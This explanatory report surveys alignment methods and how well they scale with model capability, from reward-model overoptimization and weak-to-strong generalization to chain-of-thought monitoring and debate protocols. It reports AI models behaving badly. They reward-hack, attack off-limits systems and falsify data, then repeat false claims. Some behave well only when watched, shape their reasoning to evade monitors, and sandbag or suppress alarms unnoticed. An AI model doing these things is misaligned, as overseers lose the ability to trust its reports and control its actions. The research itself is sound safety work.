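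Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early, though they thought the result might depend on their training settings. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, also recommends staying close to a reference behaviour, and reports better results than existing methods in realistic tests. For this to work, the proxy reward has to track the true reward within the reference behaviour, as his definition of reward hacking requires, so that only moving away from that behaviour causes trouble.

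A reference model that already cheats doesn't meet this condition. If it cheats in one attempt out of ten, a model that always cheats can diverge from it by as little as $\log 10$, or about 2.3, well below the 4 at the peak in the worked example. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behaviour within a tight limit on divergence. Limiting divergence is therefore a better defence against strange new behaviour than against bad behaviour the reference model already shows.

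Early stopping also has to be adjusted for each model, because the number of training steps that works for one generation might be too many for the next. Even with the right stopping point, compute beyond it doesn't help, so stopping early prevents a loss but doesn't make the method scale further.

### Growing the reward model

A developer can also raise the peak by using a larger reward model whenever the supervised model grows. In the best-of-$n$ formula, the true reward keeps rising as long as $bd$ is less than $a/2$, so $b$ has to fall by half if the optimizer goes twice as far. This is manageable because best-of-$n$ needs far more candidates to go that far. Going from $d = 2$ to $d = 4$ takes about 160,000 times as many. Reinforcement learning covers distance much faster. Gao and colleagues found that the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling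 the steps roughly doubles the distance. However, $b$ doesn't have to fall as much in reinforcement learning. If $a/b$ is 2 at the peak, doubling the distance requires an $a/b$ of about 2.7, which means cutting $b$ by about a quarter.

Using a larger reward model works if it has enough good labels to learn from and if its errors shrink on the answers the optimizer now produces. A larger model can't correct systematic mistakes in the labels. Training the reward model against attempts to fool it could help it resist known exploits, but someone still has to know which attempts succeeded.

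The same requirement applies to automatic tests, except that the developer has to improve the test instead of enlarging a reward model. Rogero finds broad agreement that tests that are harder to exploit reduce reward hacking. He also cites work by Alibaba's Qwen team, which found that hacking becomes more common as coding models become more capable than their checkers. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development to soon become extremely hard for people to follow, so that they will have to depend on AI to review AI. If the reviewing models can also obscure what they are doing, making them more capable is not enough.

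### Refreshing the labels

The third option is to keep collecting labels as the supervised model changes, which solved the earlier problem with Pong. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve in reinforcement learning. If the developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the gain becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a single reward model leaves no gain at $d = 7.39$. Two stages give a gain of 2.56 over the same total distance, and four give 5.12. This calculation, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that distances add up across stages and that $a$ and $b$ stay the same each time. It must also fail for very short stages, where the original formula doesn't hold.

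The important assumption, about $a$ and $b$, requires people to judge the answers in the last stage as well as they judged those in the first. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose answers remain easy to assess, but it fails if later answers contain faults that labellers can't recognise. Fresh labels also don't remove the loss from random noise, which affects $a$.

Even when the condition holds, refreshing the labels takes more human work. If each stage covers the same distance, going ten times as far takes ten times as many stages, each with a new round of labels. The true reward can keep rising with optimization, but only as fast as people can supply good judgments. An AI judge could supply them faster, as long as it doesn't make the mistakes the optimizer has learned to exploit.

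## Methods that use the supervised model's own abilities

A model that can write good payment software probably also has information about which of its changes are faulty. Several alignment methods try to use this kind of knowledge. Developers have to keep improving external labels and reward models as the supervised model grows, but these methods should have more knowledge to use in each generation, which makes them the natural candidates for scaling with capability.

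### Weak-to-strong generalization

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used it as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, and its score served as the ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes their measure of success, the performance gap recovered (PGR), as

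$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the small supervisor scores 60%, the student's ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of zero. PGR measures how much of the student's ability the labels brought out, so two students with the same error rate can have different PGRs. A larger student with a ceiling of 96% that also scored 75% would have a PGR of 42%.

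Burns and colleagues expected the student to do better because pretraining has already taught it most of what the task requires, so the labels only have to indicate which task the developer wants. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites one of their results as supporting evidence. The effect appeared even when they kept the student's internal representations fixed and trained only a simple readout on top, so the labels could only select among features the model already had.

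The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the capability gap was small | Falls |
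| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Rises or stays roughly constant |

The preference task matters most for alignment because it is the step of RLHF that trains the reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They had more success on the language tasks with a loss that lets the student disagree with its supervisor. In simplified form, the loss for each example is

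$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-\alpha)\log p(\text{weak label}) - \alpha\log p(\text{student's own answer})$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gives to an answer. Suppose the supervisor labels a change "faulty" and the student leans towards "sound". The loss is lowest when the student gives "sound" a probability of $\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 0.75$ it keeps its own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it will also entrench an answer that the student has confidently got wrong.

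Burns and colleagues used a chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next. This helped considerably on chess, but made little difference on the language tasks and none on the preference task. None of their methods worked on every task, and they present them as proofs of concept.

Extra training on weak labels can also make the student less accurate. When the capability gap was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once, because it had begun to copy its supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points to the PGR on that task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. With unlimited labels, a student trained this way should imitate its supervisor perfectly. Encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's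 errors than smaller ones did.

### Later results and doubts

Researchers outside OpenAI have since reproduced the effect. Following an earlier reproduction by Scherlis and colleagues, Goel and colleagues studied 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks. They examined whether differences in what the two models know could explain how a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) extended the method to interactive tasks, where a model takes a series of actions. Training on a weak model's imperfect attempts recovered up to 39.4% of the ceiling model's performance. In one setting, the student beat the model trained on expert demonstrations, so the "ceiling" is not always the best a model can do.

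Two models can complement each other only where their mistakes differ. *CritICL* (2026) compared the kinds of mistakes made by two Qwen models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and the other with 72 billion. Seven of the ten most common kinds were the same, and the rank correlation between the two lists was 0.79. A developer can use the small model's failures to anticipate the large one's, but labels can't bring out knowledge that neither model has.

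Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about people supervising superhuman models. Such models will have learned a great deal about how people think, so they may imitate a human overseer's errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4's training text also contained many examples of people doing the tasks in the experiments well, whereas nobody has written down superhuman answers. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem that Yang and colleagues found. Strong models sometimes behaved well where their weak supervisors could check and badly where the supervisors could not, and this became more pronounced as the capability gap grew.

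### Reasoning over a written specification

Deliberative alignment relies on the supervised model's ability to read and reason. The developer writes a specification of how the model should behave and trains the model to work out in its chain of thought how the specification applies before it answers. For example, a widow might ask a bank's chatbot for a list of payments from her late husband's account. A rule about privacy and a rule about helping bereaved customers both apply, and a model that can reason about the purpose of each rule is more likely to handle the request well than one that has only seen similar conversations. A more capable model should apply the rules better, and a longer chain of thought lets it consider them more fully.

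OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company taught it to Astra, the flagship model it released in September, through a large and varied set of worked examples. OpenAI also tested giving models a written policy on when to ask for a user's approval, such as before a purchase. In simulated office work, the policy cut the rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. OpenAI had already trained Astra to be careful about such actions, which left the policy less to improve.

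The wording of a rule can greatly affect how a model behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules excluded it more explicitly. In a subset of runs chosen because violations were likely, Astra considered the limits of its task in every chain of thought and still often went beyond them. It also often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much that influenced its actions.

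The same uncertainty makes the benefit of longer reasoning hard to measure. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a very high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum. If violations fell as reasoning grew longer, the model might be applying the rules more carefully, or it might be recognising the test more often. Researchers would need tasks that the model treats as real at every setting to distinguish between these explanations.

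### Self-critique and confessions

In self-critique, a model looks for faults in its own answer and corrects them, as in the first stage of Constitutional AI. A better model can recognize more kinds of fault, but it also makes fewer easy mistakes to begin with. Suppose a model makes eight careless slips and two misunderstandings in 100 answers, and its critiques catch 60% of the slips and 10% of the misunderstandings, which is half of all the faults. If the next model makes two slips and two misunderstandings, critiques of the same quality catch only 35% of the faults. Fewer faults remain after critique, but that is because the model made fewer slips in the first place.

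A confession is a separate report, written after the task, in which the model states whether it broke an instruction or took a shortcut. It requires honesty more than skill at finding faults. The developer can reward the report for accuracy alone, so the model doesn't lose its reward for the task by admitting that it cheated. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, mentions confessions as a way to train monitors with direct access to a network's internals. The model writing the report can use information that never appears in its answer.

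Someone still has to grade the reports. If the model admits that it edited a particular test file, the grader can confirm this quickly, whereas finding the edit without the admission might take hours. A false denial is much harder to catch, and a grader who never finds the cheating will reward the denial.

A confession is only useful if the model is honest about its misbehavior. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. A model that misbehaves this rarely could lie about it every time and still be honest in 99.8% of its reports. In 20,000 further runs with prompts that explained the harm of inaccurate data, Astra falsified nothing, so preventing the misconduct may be easier than getting the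 model to admit it.

OpenAI's own tests of whether models report finished work honestly found a difference in the same direction as Apollo's main result. On coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra.

### Values learned in pretraining

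Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, sorts current alignment training into two classes. One makes good behaviour part of reinforcement learning towards a goal, usually by having an AI judge reward actions that fit a specification or constitution. Pachocki says this works very well in ordinary cases but is brittle because it depends on which situations the training covered. His example is the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke into systems outside their task, against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

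The other class of methods draws on what a model learns from its pretraining text, which contains many examples of good and bad conduct. Developers can write extra documents that encourage good values, or steer the model towards the parts of the text where characters behave well. This saves human labour, because people have already written most of the material. A model with a broad grasp of human values could also apply them in situations nobody had prepared examples for.

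Pachocki says that these values may not survive further optimization. If a model's thinking starts out generally well-meaning, enough training on very hard objectives can teach it motivated reasoning, which distorts well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

Using both approaches doesn't guarantee a solution. Values from pretraining are most useful in situations that the reinforcement learning examples don't cover, but reinforcement learning may also weaken those values. OpenAI invests in both approaches, and Pachocki reports real progress with Astra. He also says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalize from training, and that being able to test alignment methods is therefore arguably more important than the methods themselves.

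### Ability and willingness

All these methods work only if training has disposed the model to use its abilities as the developer intends. The central objection to them is that greater capability supplies the abilities but not this disposition. A student model may know the right answer and still give the one its supervisor expects. A model that reasons well about a rule can use that skill to find a loophole, and one that knows it cheated can deny it.

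Willingness can nevertheless improve from one generation to the next. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra extremely hard hacking tasks with a tempting shortcut through systems that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In simulations of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not build training environments to target the hacking test, so the result is some evidence that good behaviour generalized.

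OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes in training, from the pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning, and not to capability itself. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the coding simulations, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction in serious flags was about as large after excluding the cases where either model mentioned a test, though this can't account for awareness that a model doesn't put into words. Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour in its own short evaluation weak evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The results show that a developer can make a more capable model behave better in tests, but not that the improvement will come without the extra training.

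### Why chain-of-thought monitoring looked scalable

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a good test of the objection because OpenAI chose it as its main approach to checking how models generalize. A second model reads the supervised model's reasoning and looks for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki explains that much of a reasoning model's capability comes from this text. If the developer rewards only the outcome, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its reasoning. The process that makes the model more capable should then also make its plans easier to read, without relying on the model to volunteer them. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users partly to avoid pressure to make the text more presentable.

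The monitor may not have to be very capable either. Coffey and colleagues had one model sell another a used car with a failing transmission and instructed the seller to conceal the fault. A monitor with only 2 billion parameters read the seller's reasoning and warned the buyer of deception, even when the seller had 235 billion. Buyers with a monitor declined to buy more often, but less capable buyers often accepted a bad deal even after a warning. Sellers who knew about the monitor changed their behaviour but did not entirely stop concealing the fault.

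OpenAI tests monitors by asking them questions with known answers, such as whether a hint affected the model's response. The score is essentially the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions, and they generally did better when the chain of thought was longer.

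### Why OpenAI relies on it less

Monitors scored lower with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, whether they read only the chain of thought or the full record. When they read only the chain of thought, most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing, before acting. On two of the tests, a gap remained even when the chains were long. In one of these, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its reasoning read as though it had reached them independently.

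Monitors that saw only actions scored higher with Astra than with the other model, but a higher score is not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and the monitors' score rose because Astra hid the figures more conspicuously.

Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. One set of tests gives a model a problem and an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to avoid certain keywords. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk, then answered correctly.

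Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other models, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. They have also become much more capable without any written reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought may have become about ten times longer.

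An unchanged monitor can catch a smaller share of harmful tasks in this way. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful tasks when the model has to write out its reasoning and 40% when it sees only actions. If 80% of harmful tasks need written reasoning, the monitor catches 80% overall. If better models need written reasoning for only 30% of them, it catches 55%. Chain-of-thought monitoring scales with capability as long as the added capability comes from text that a monitor can read, but some of Astra's added capability came from elsewhere.

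OpenAI still finds the method useful. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring. Astra did not seem able to hide complex reasoning in innocent-looking text, and in one set of sabotage tests a sensitive monitor with the full record caught nearly every attempt. But Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without alerting monitors built to detect this, and it sometimes kept OpenAI's production system from raising its most urgent alarm. OpenAI says it will not accept a decline beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that alignment generalizes.

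It is uncertain why Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the text, and quite confident that the model's architecture does not explain the change. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts' alarm at Astra's "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried mainly that other companies would take the design further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Pachocki had co-written a paper in mid-2025 that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

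### Which safety scores rise with capability

*Safetywashing* offers a broader way to see which safety properties improve as models do. Its researchers took dozens of open language models and gave each a single capability score from its results on standard benchmarks:

$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{b} w_j z_{ij}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s normalised result on benchmark $j$. The weights $w_j$ come from the first principal component, the weighted combination of results that varies most across the models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with this capability score. Among models with only pretraining, the score had a correlation of 0.96 with training compute, so it is a reasonable measure of scale.

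adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarise the results. About half of the safety benchmarks had a high correlation with capability.

| Relation to capability | What the benchmarks measured |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Fit with human preferences, scalable oversight, truthfulness, resistance to fixed attacks |
| Fairly weak | Bias, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, most measures of calibration |
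| Negative | Avoiding sycophancy, lacking knowledge useful for making weapons |

Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. More capable models tend to score higher on many of these tests, so the positive results need careful reading. One of the oversight benchmarks was QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. A high score on it does not show that a weaker overseer could supervise the model. Truthfulness tests can fail to distinguish knowing the answer from being honest about it. For this reason, adamk and colleagues recommend separate tests of honesty, which would also help distinguish willingness from ability.

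nostalgebraist, one of the readers who questioned the statistics, asked about the slope, which measures how much a safety score rises with capability. When capability scores are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of the safety score. The score on a benchmark with a correlation of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 1 point therefore rises by 0.95 points for each unit of capability, while the score on one with a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10 points rises by 5. Ranking by correlation alone would put the first benchmark ahead, even though its score rises much less. adamk agreed that the spread of scores matters and said that the researchers had used correlations mainly to have one standard measure.

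Another reader, shash42, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a correlation may arise because both have increased over time. Anyone could also lower the correlation by including more models with particular safety training. adamk accepted that the correlations do not show cause and may change with new models or methods. For example, truthfulness had correlated less with capability among weaker models. He thought the method made most sense for models that had received the same kinds of training. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol don't meet that condition because OpenAI changed its safety training between them.

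## What a limited judge can verify in principle

In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, and training rewards the winner. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so a developer can use the debaters' abilities without assuming that either is honest. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and asked how hard a question the judge could settle if both debaters played perfectly.

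Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that has limited time. This let them get an exact answer about what the judge can verify by using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They call the results "analogies only", since no theorem of this kind can predict how people and trained models will behave. But the theorems do show which assumptions debate depends on.

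### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theorists study how the work needed to answer a yes-or-no question grows with the question's length, $n$. P contains the questions a computer can settle in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$. One example is whether two towns are less than 100 km apart by road.

NP contains the questions where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof takes far longer. One example is whether a school can schedule its exams in five days without any pupil having two at once. Anyone can check a finished timetable for clashes, but finding a timetable that works may mean trying an enormous number of combinations.

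PSPACE contains the questions a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A program can answer this by exploring one line of play at a time and reusing the same memory, but the number of lines grows exponentially with the number of turns.

Every question in P is also in NP, and every question in NP is also in PSPACE. Most theorists believe PSPACE contains much harder questions than NP, though nobody has proved it.

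### One adviser and two debaters

A judge working alone in polynomial time can settle the questions in P. If an adviser supplies evidence for the judge to check, the judge can settle the questions in NP. The adviser can be far more capable than the judge and need not be trustworthy, because invalid evidence fails the check. Irving and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning with a human evaluator, in which a model can find a solution the person could not, as long as the person can recognise it.

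Hearing evidence from one adviser does not help a judge much in verifying that an option is the best available. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. If Alice recommends Alaska, the judge can't tell whether there is a better destination. But if the judge can compare any two places, a second debater, Bob, can win by naming a better one, so Alice's best strategy is to start with the best. If Bob suggests Bali, Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. Each reply can change the verdict, and the debate continues until one side has nothing more to add.

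In the table below, $q$ is the question, $H$ is the judge's program, and $x$ and $y$ are statements by Alice and Bob. The symbol $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every".

| Statements | What the judge can settle | Complexity class | Comparable way to train a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q)$ | P | Supervised learning |
| One | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP | Reinforcement learning |
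| Two | $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P, a level above NP | Two-round games |
| Polynomially many | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\dots)$ | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The last row is the main theorem. For any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal play gives the right answer. The proof uses the fact that every such question can be restated as whether Alice can win a certain game whatever moves Bob makes, and the judge can tell who won from the final position. Similarly, a novice at Go can't say who should win from the opening position, but can count the score after two perfect players have finished.

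A judge with a single adviser can also verify answers to any problem in PSPACE, if the judge asks many rounds of randomly chosen questions. But the standard proof turns the original question into algebra, which doesn't work when some of the steps depend on a person's opinion. In practice, a user often has only one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that experiments have found judges less accurate with a single adviser than with a debate, at least when the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

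### A million leaves and one check

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a debate can narrow a large claim to a small one. There are 82,025 primes between 1 and $2^{20}$ (1,048,576). Suppose Alice claims there are 82,026. The judge can test whether one number is prime but doesn't have time to test a million.

Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. She gives 43,390 for the lower half, which is correct, and 38,636 for the upper half, which is one too many. The total is wrong, so at least one of the two counts has to be wrong. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to split that in two as well. After 20 splits a single number is left, say 1,022,117, which Alice claims is prime. The judge finds that it equals 1,009 × 1,013, so Bob wins.

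The full argument is a tree with about a million leaves, but the judge checked only 20 sums and one leaf. If Alice had given the right total and split it correctly each time, Bob could not have led the judge to a false leaf. If the range were a thousand times as large, the debate would need only about ten more splits.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured the judge's work by counting how many bits of the question and the debate the judge has to read. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit of $s$ simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs, which takes

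$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. For a circuit of about a million operations that is 23 bits, and for about a billion it is 33. They also proved that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge can't manage with fewer than $\log_2 n$.

This is an excellent result for the labour sense of scaling, but it measures the judge's work in bits rather than time, and a single leaf of a scientific argument could take an expert a day to check. Each debate also needs its own check, so human hours still rise with the number of debates. Irving and colleagues suggest training a reward model to do most of the judging. This model could be less capable than the debaters if judging is easier than debating. The developer also doesn't have to run debates after training, because by then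 the model should have learned to give answers it could defend.

### The cost of being honest

The theorem about PSPACE assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. If they debated the number of primes up to $2^{200}$, the judge would still need only 200 splits and one primality check. But an honest Alice would have to know the exact count, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for $n$-bit numbers, or about $10^{30}$ here. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. A dishonest Alice can make up a number, but Bob would need a calculation similar to the honest Alice's to find out which half is wrong, so neither debater could carry out an honest strategy even though one exists.

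*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes debate protocols that limit the work of the honest debater as well as the judge. In one version, based on cross-examination, one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a step it disputes. An honest debater needs only enough time to carry out the computation and the protocol. With that much time, the debater arguing for the correct answer has the larger expected reward, even against an opponent with more time.

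Some steps may depend on a human judgment, such as whether a letter is polite. People disagree about this, so the protocol treats the answer as a probability. Alice might claim that 70% of people would call the letter polite. If Bob disputes this, the judge can ask a sample of people. A sample of 100 can distinguish 70% from 50% fairly reliably. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the debaters' work in such a protocol is polynomial in the size of the question, while the number of questions put to people grows less than linearly.

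Alice, however, has to write out an argument detailed enough for a person to check any part of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to software. The model that wrote the change would have to document how and why every part works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. That is feasible for some programs, but many correct answers don't come with a complete written justification.

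### Obfuscated arguments

A debater can avoid writing everything out by expanding only the parts the other side disputes, as in the debate about primes. In the software example, Bob might claim that a function returns the wrong value. Alice traces through the function, and Bob disputes her description of a library it uses. She cites the library's documentation, and he replies that the bank runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version is running. This is called recursive debate, because each dispute leads to a smaller one.

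Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious weakness of this method in 2020, called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can find the false one.

Suppose Alice claims that 1,022,117 is prime. Bob learns that she is wrong by running the Miller–Rabin test, which can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice then splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob has to choose the range where she is lying, then choose again after the next split. If he guesses each time, his chance of ending at one of the factors, 1,009 or 1,013, is about one in half a million. He could easily factor a number this small, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor the product of two primes hundreds of digits long, and RSA encryption depends on that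 difficulty.

The tree has the same shape as before and the judge does the same kind of check, but now the honest debater almost always loses. The judge could run the Miller–Rabin test here too, but most arguments have no equivalent shortcut. The judge also can't side with Bob whenever Bob claims there is a flaw he can't find, because a dishonest Bob could then defeat any long, correct argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscation appeared without prompting in Barnes's earlier experiments.

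### Prover-estimator debate

In their 2025 protocol, Bob no longer has to find the false subclaim. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She gains if she is right about the direction of his error and loses if she is wrong. People judge the final round.

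Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, says 90% is too low, and the judge checks it. She gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. To gain on average, she has to know something Bob's probabilities don't reflect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using computation comparable to hers, can find probabilities that leave her almost no such advantage.

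An honest Alice wins only under two conditions. She has to be able to answer every subclaim that could come up, which the researchers call provability. Her argument also has to be stable, so that small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, however the errors coincide, then a $\rho$-stable argument satisfies

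$$P(\text{conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and Alice claims that most did. The researchers show that this argument has a $\rho$ of 4, so if each study's result has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion changes at most 4% of the time. An argument with 20 steps that all have to be right has a $\rho$ of 20, so a 1% chance of error in each step could change its conclusion up to 20% of the time.

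If every efficient way to break down a correct claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. It still rejects false claims, because Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice whether or not her argument is stable. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. This is a sensible tradeoff when a wrong answer could do serious harm, although a developer whose model often loses debates when it is right will be tempted to skip them.

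A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the earlier preprint's main theorem. The error came from the preprint's definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities. The corrected definition limits how much each subclaim's overall probability can change.

Even with the correction, the guarantee takes a lot of computation. If the argument has $d$ levels with $q$ subclaims at each split, Bob has to keep Alice's unearned reward below about $1/\rho^{d+1}$. The bound on his computation grows with the inverse square of this amount and with $2^{3q}$, because he has to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. For a claim that splits in two 20 times, where both halves have to be true, $\rho$ is 2 and the inverse-square factor alone is $2^{42}$, or about 4.4 trillion. Writing out all of the roughly one million leaves would take far less computation.

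By these bounds, the protocol saves work on very large arguments only if they are stable enough that $\rho^2$ is less than $q$, the number of subclaims per split. If $\rho$ is 4, each split needs more than 16 subclaims, which makes $2^{3q}$ more than 280 trillion. These are worst-case upper limits, and a trained model might estimate probabilities well with much less computation. The result proves that obfuscation can be overcome in principle, but it doesn't yet provide a practical method.

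### When the judge is wrong at a leaf

All these theorems define the correct answer by the judge's verdicts on the smallest questions, which are the leaves of the debate tree. Random errors in these verdicts do limited damage because the judge checks only one leaf per debate. If the judge gets 5% of leaves wrong at random, the wrong debater wins about 5% of the time, whether the tree has a thousand leaves or a million.

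Systematic errors are much worse because a dishonest debater can aim for them. Suppose the judge of the debate about primes tests only divisors up to 1,000, and so wrongly accepts 1,022,117 as prime. Alice can put her one false count there and keep every other count correct. Bob then has no other false leaf to show the judge, so he loses. A judge who is right about almost every leaf can therefore still be wrong about the total whenever Alice wants. More capable debaters may be better at finding such weak points, just as an optimizer learns to exploit a reward model.

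Debate has a partial remedy, since Bob can tell the judge to try dividing by 1,009. An error that comes from ignorance lasts only if no further statement can correct it. A bias that survives full discussion, such as a preference for whichever side sounds more confident, is harder to remove. Stable arguments also reduce the effect of any one bad judgment, but they depend on each judgment rarely being wrong, which fails if people make the same mistake about most of the subclaims. A developer would have to find out which kinds of claims people judge reliably and design debates to end on those.

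### Training that misses the equilibrium

A winning honest strategy is useful only if training finds it. Irving and colleagues based their hopes on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and said this claim had to be tested. They also hoped that self-play, in which copies of a model train against each other, would find an equilibrium where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They warned that training might instead cycle, with debaters learning to be honest, forgetting how to counter lies, and then losing to dishonest opponents.

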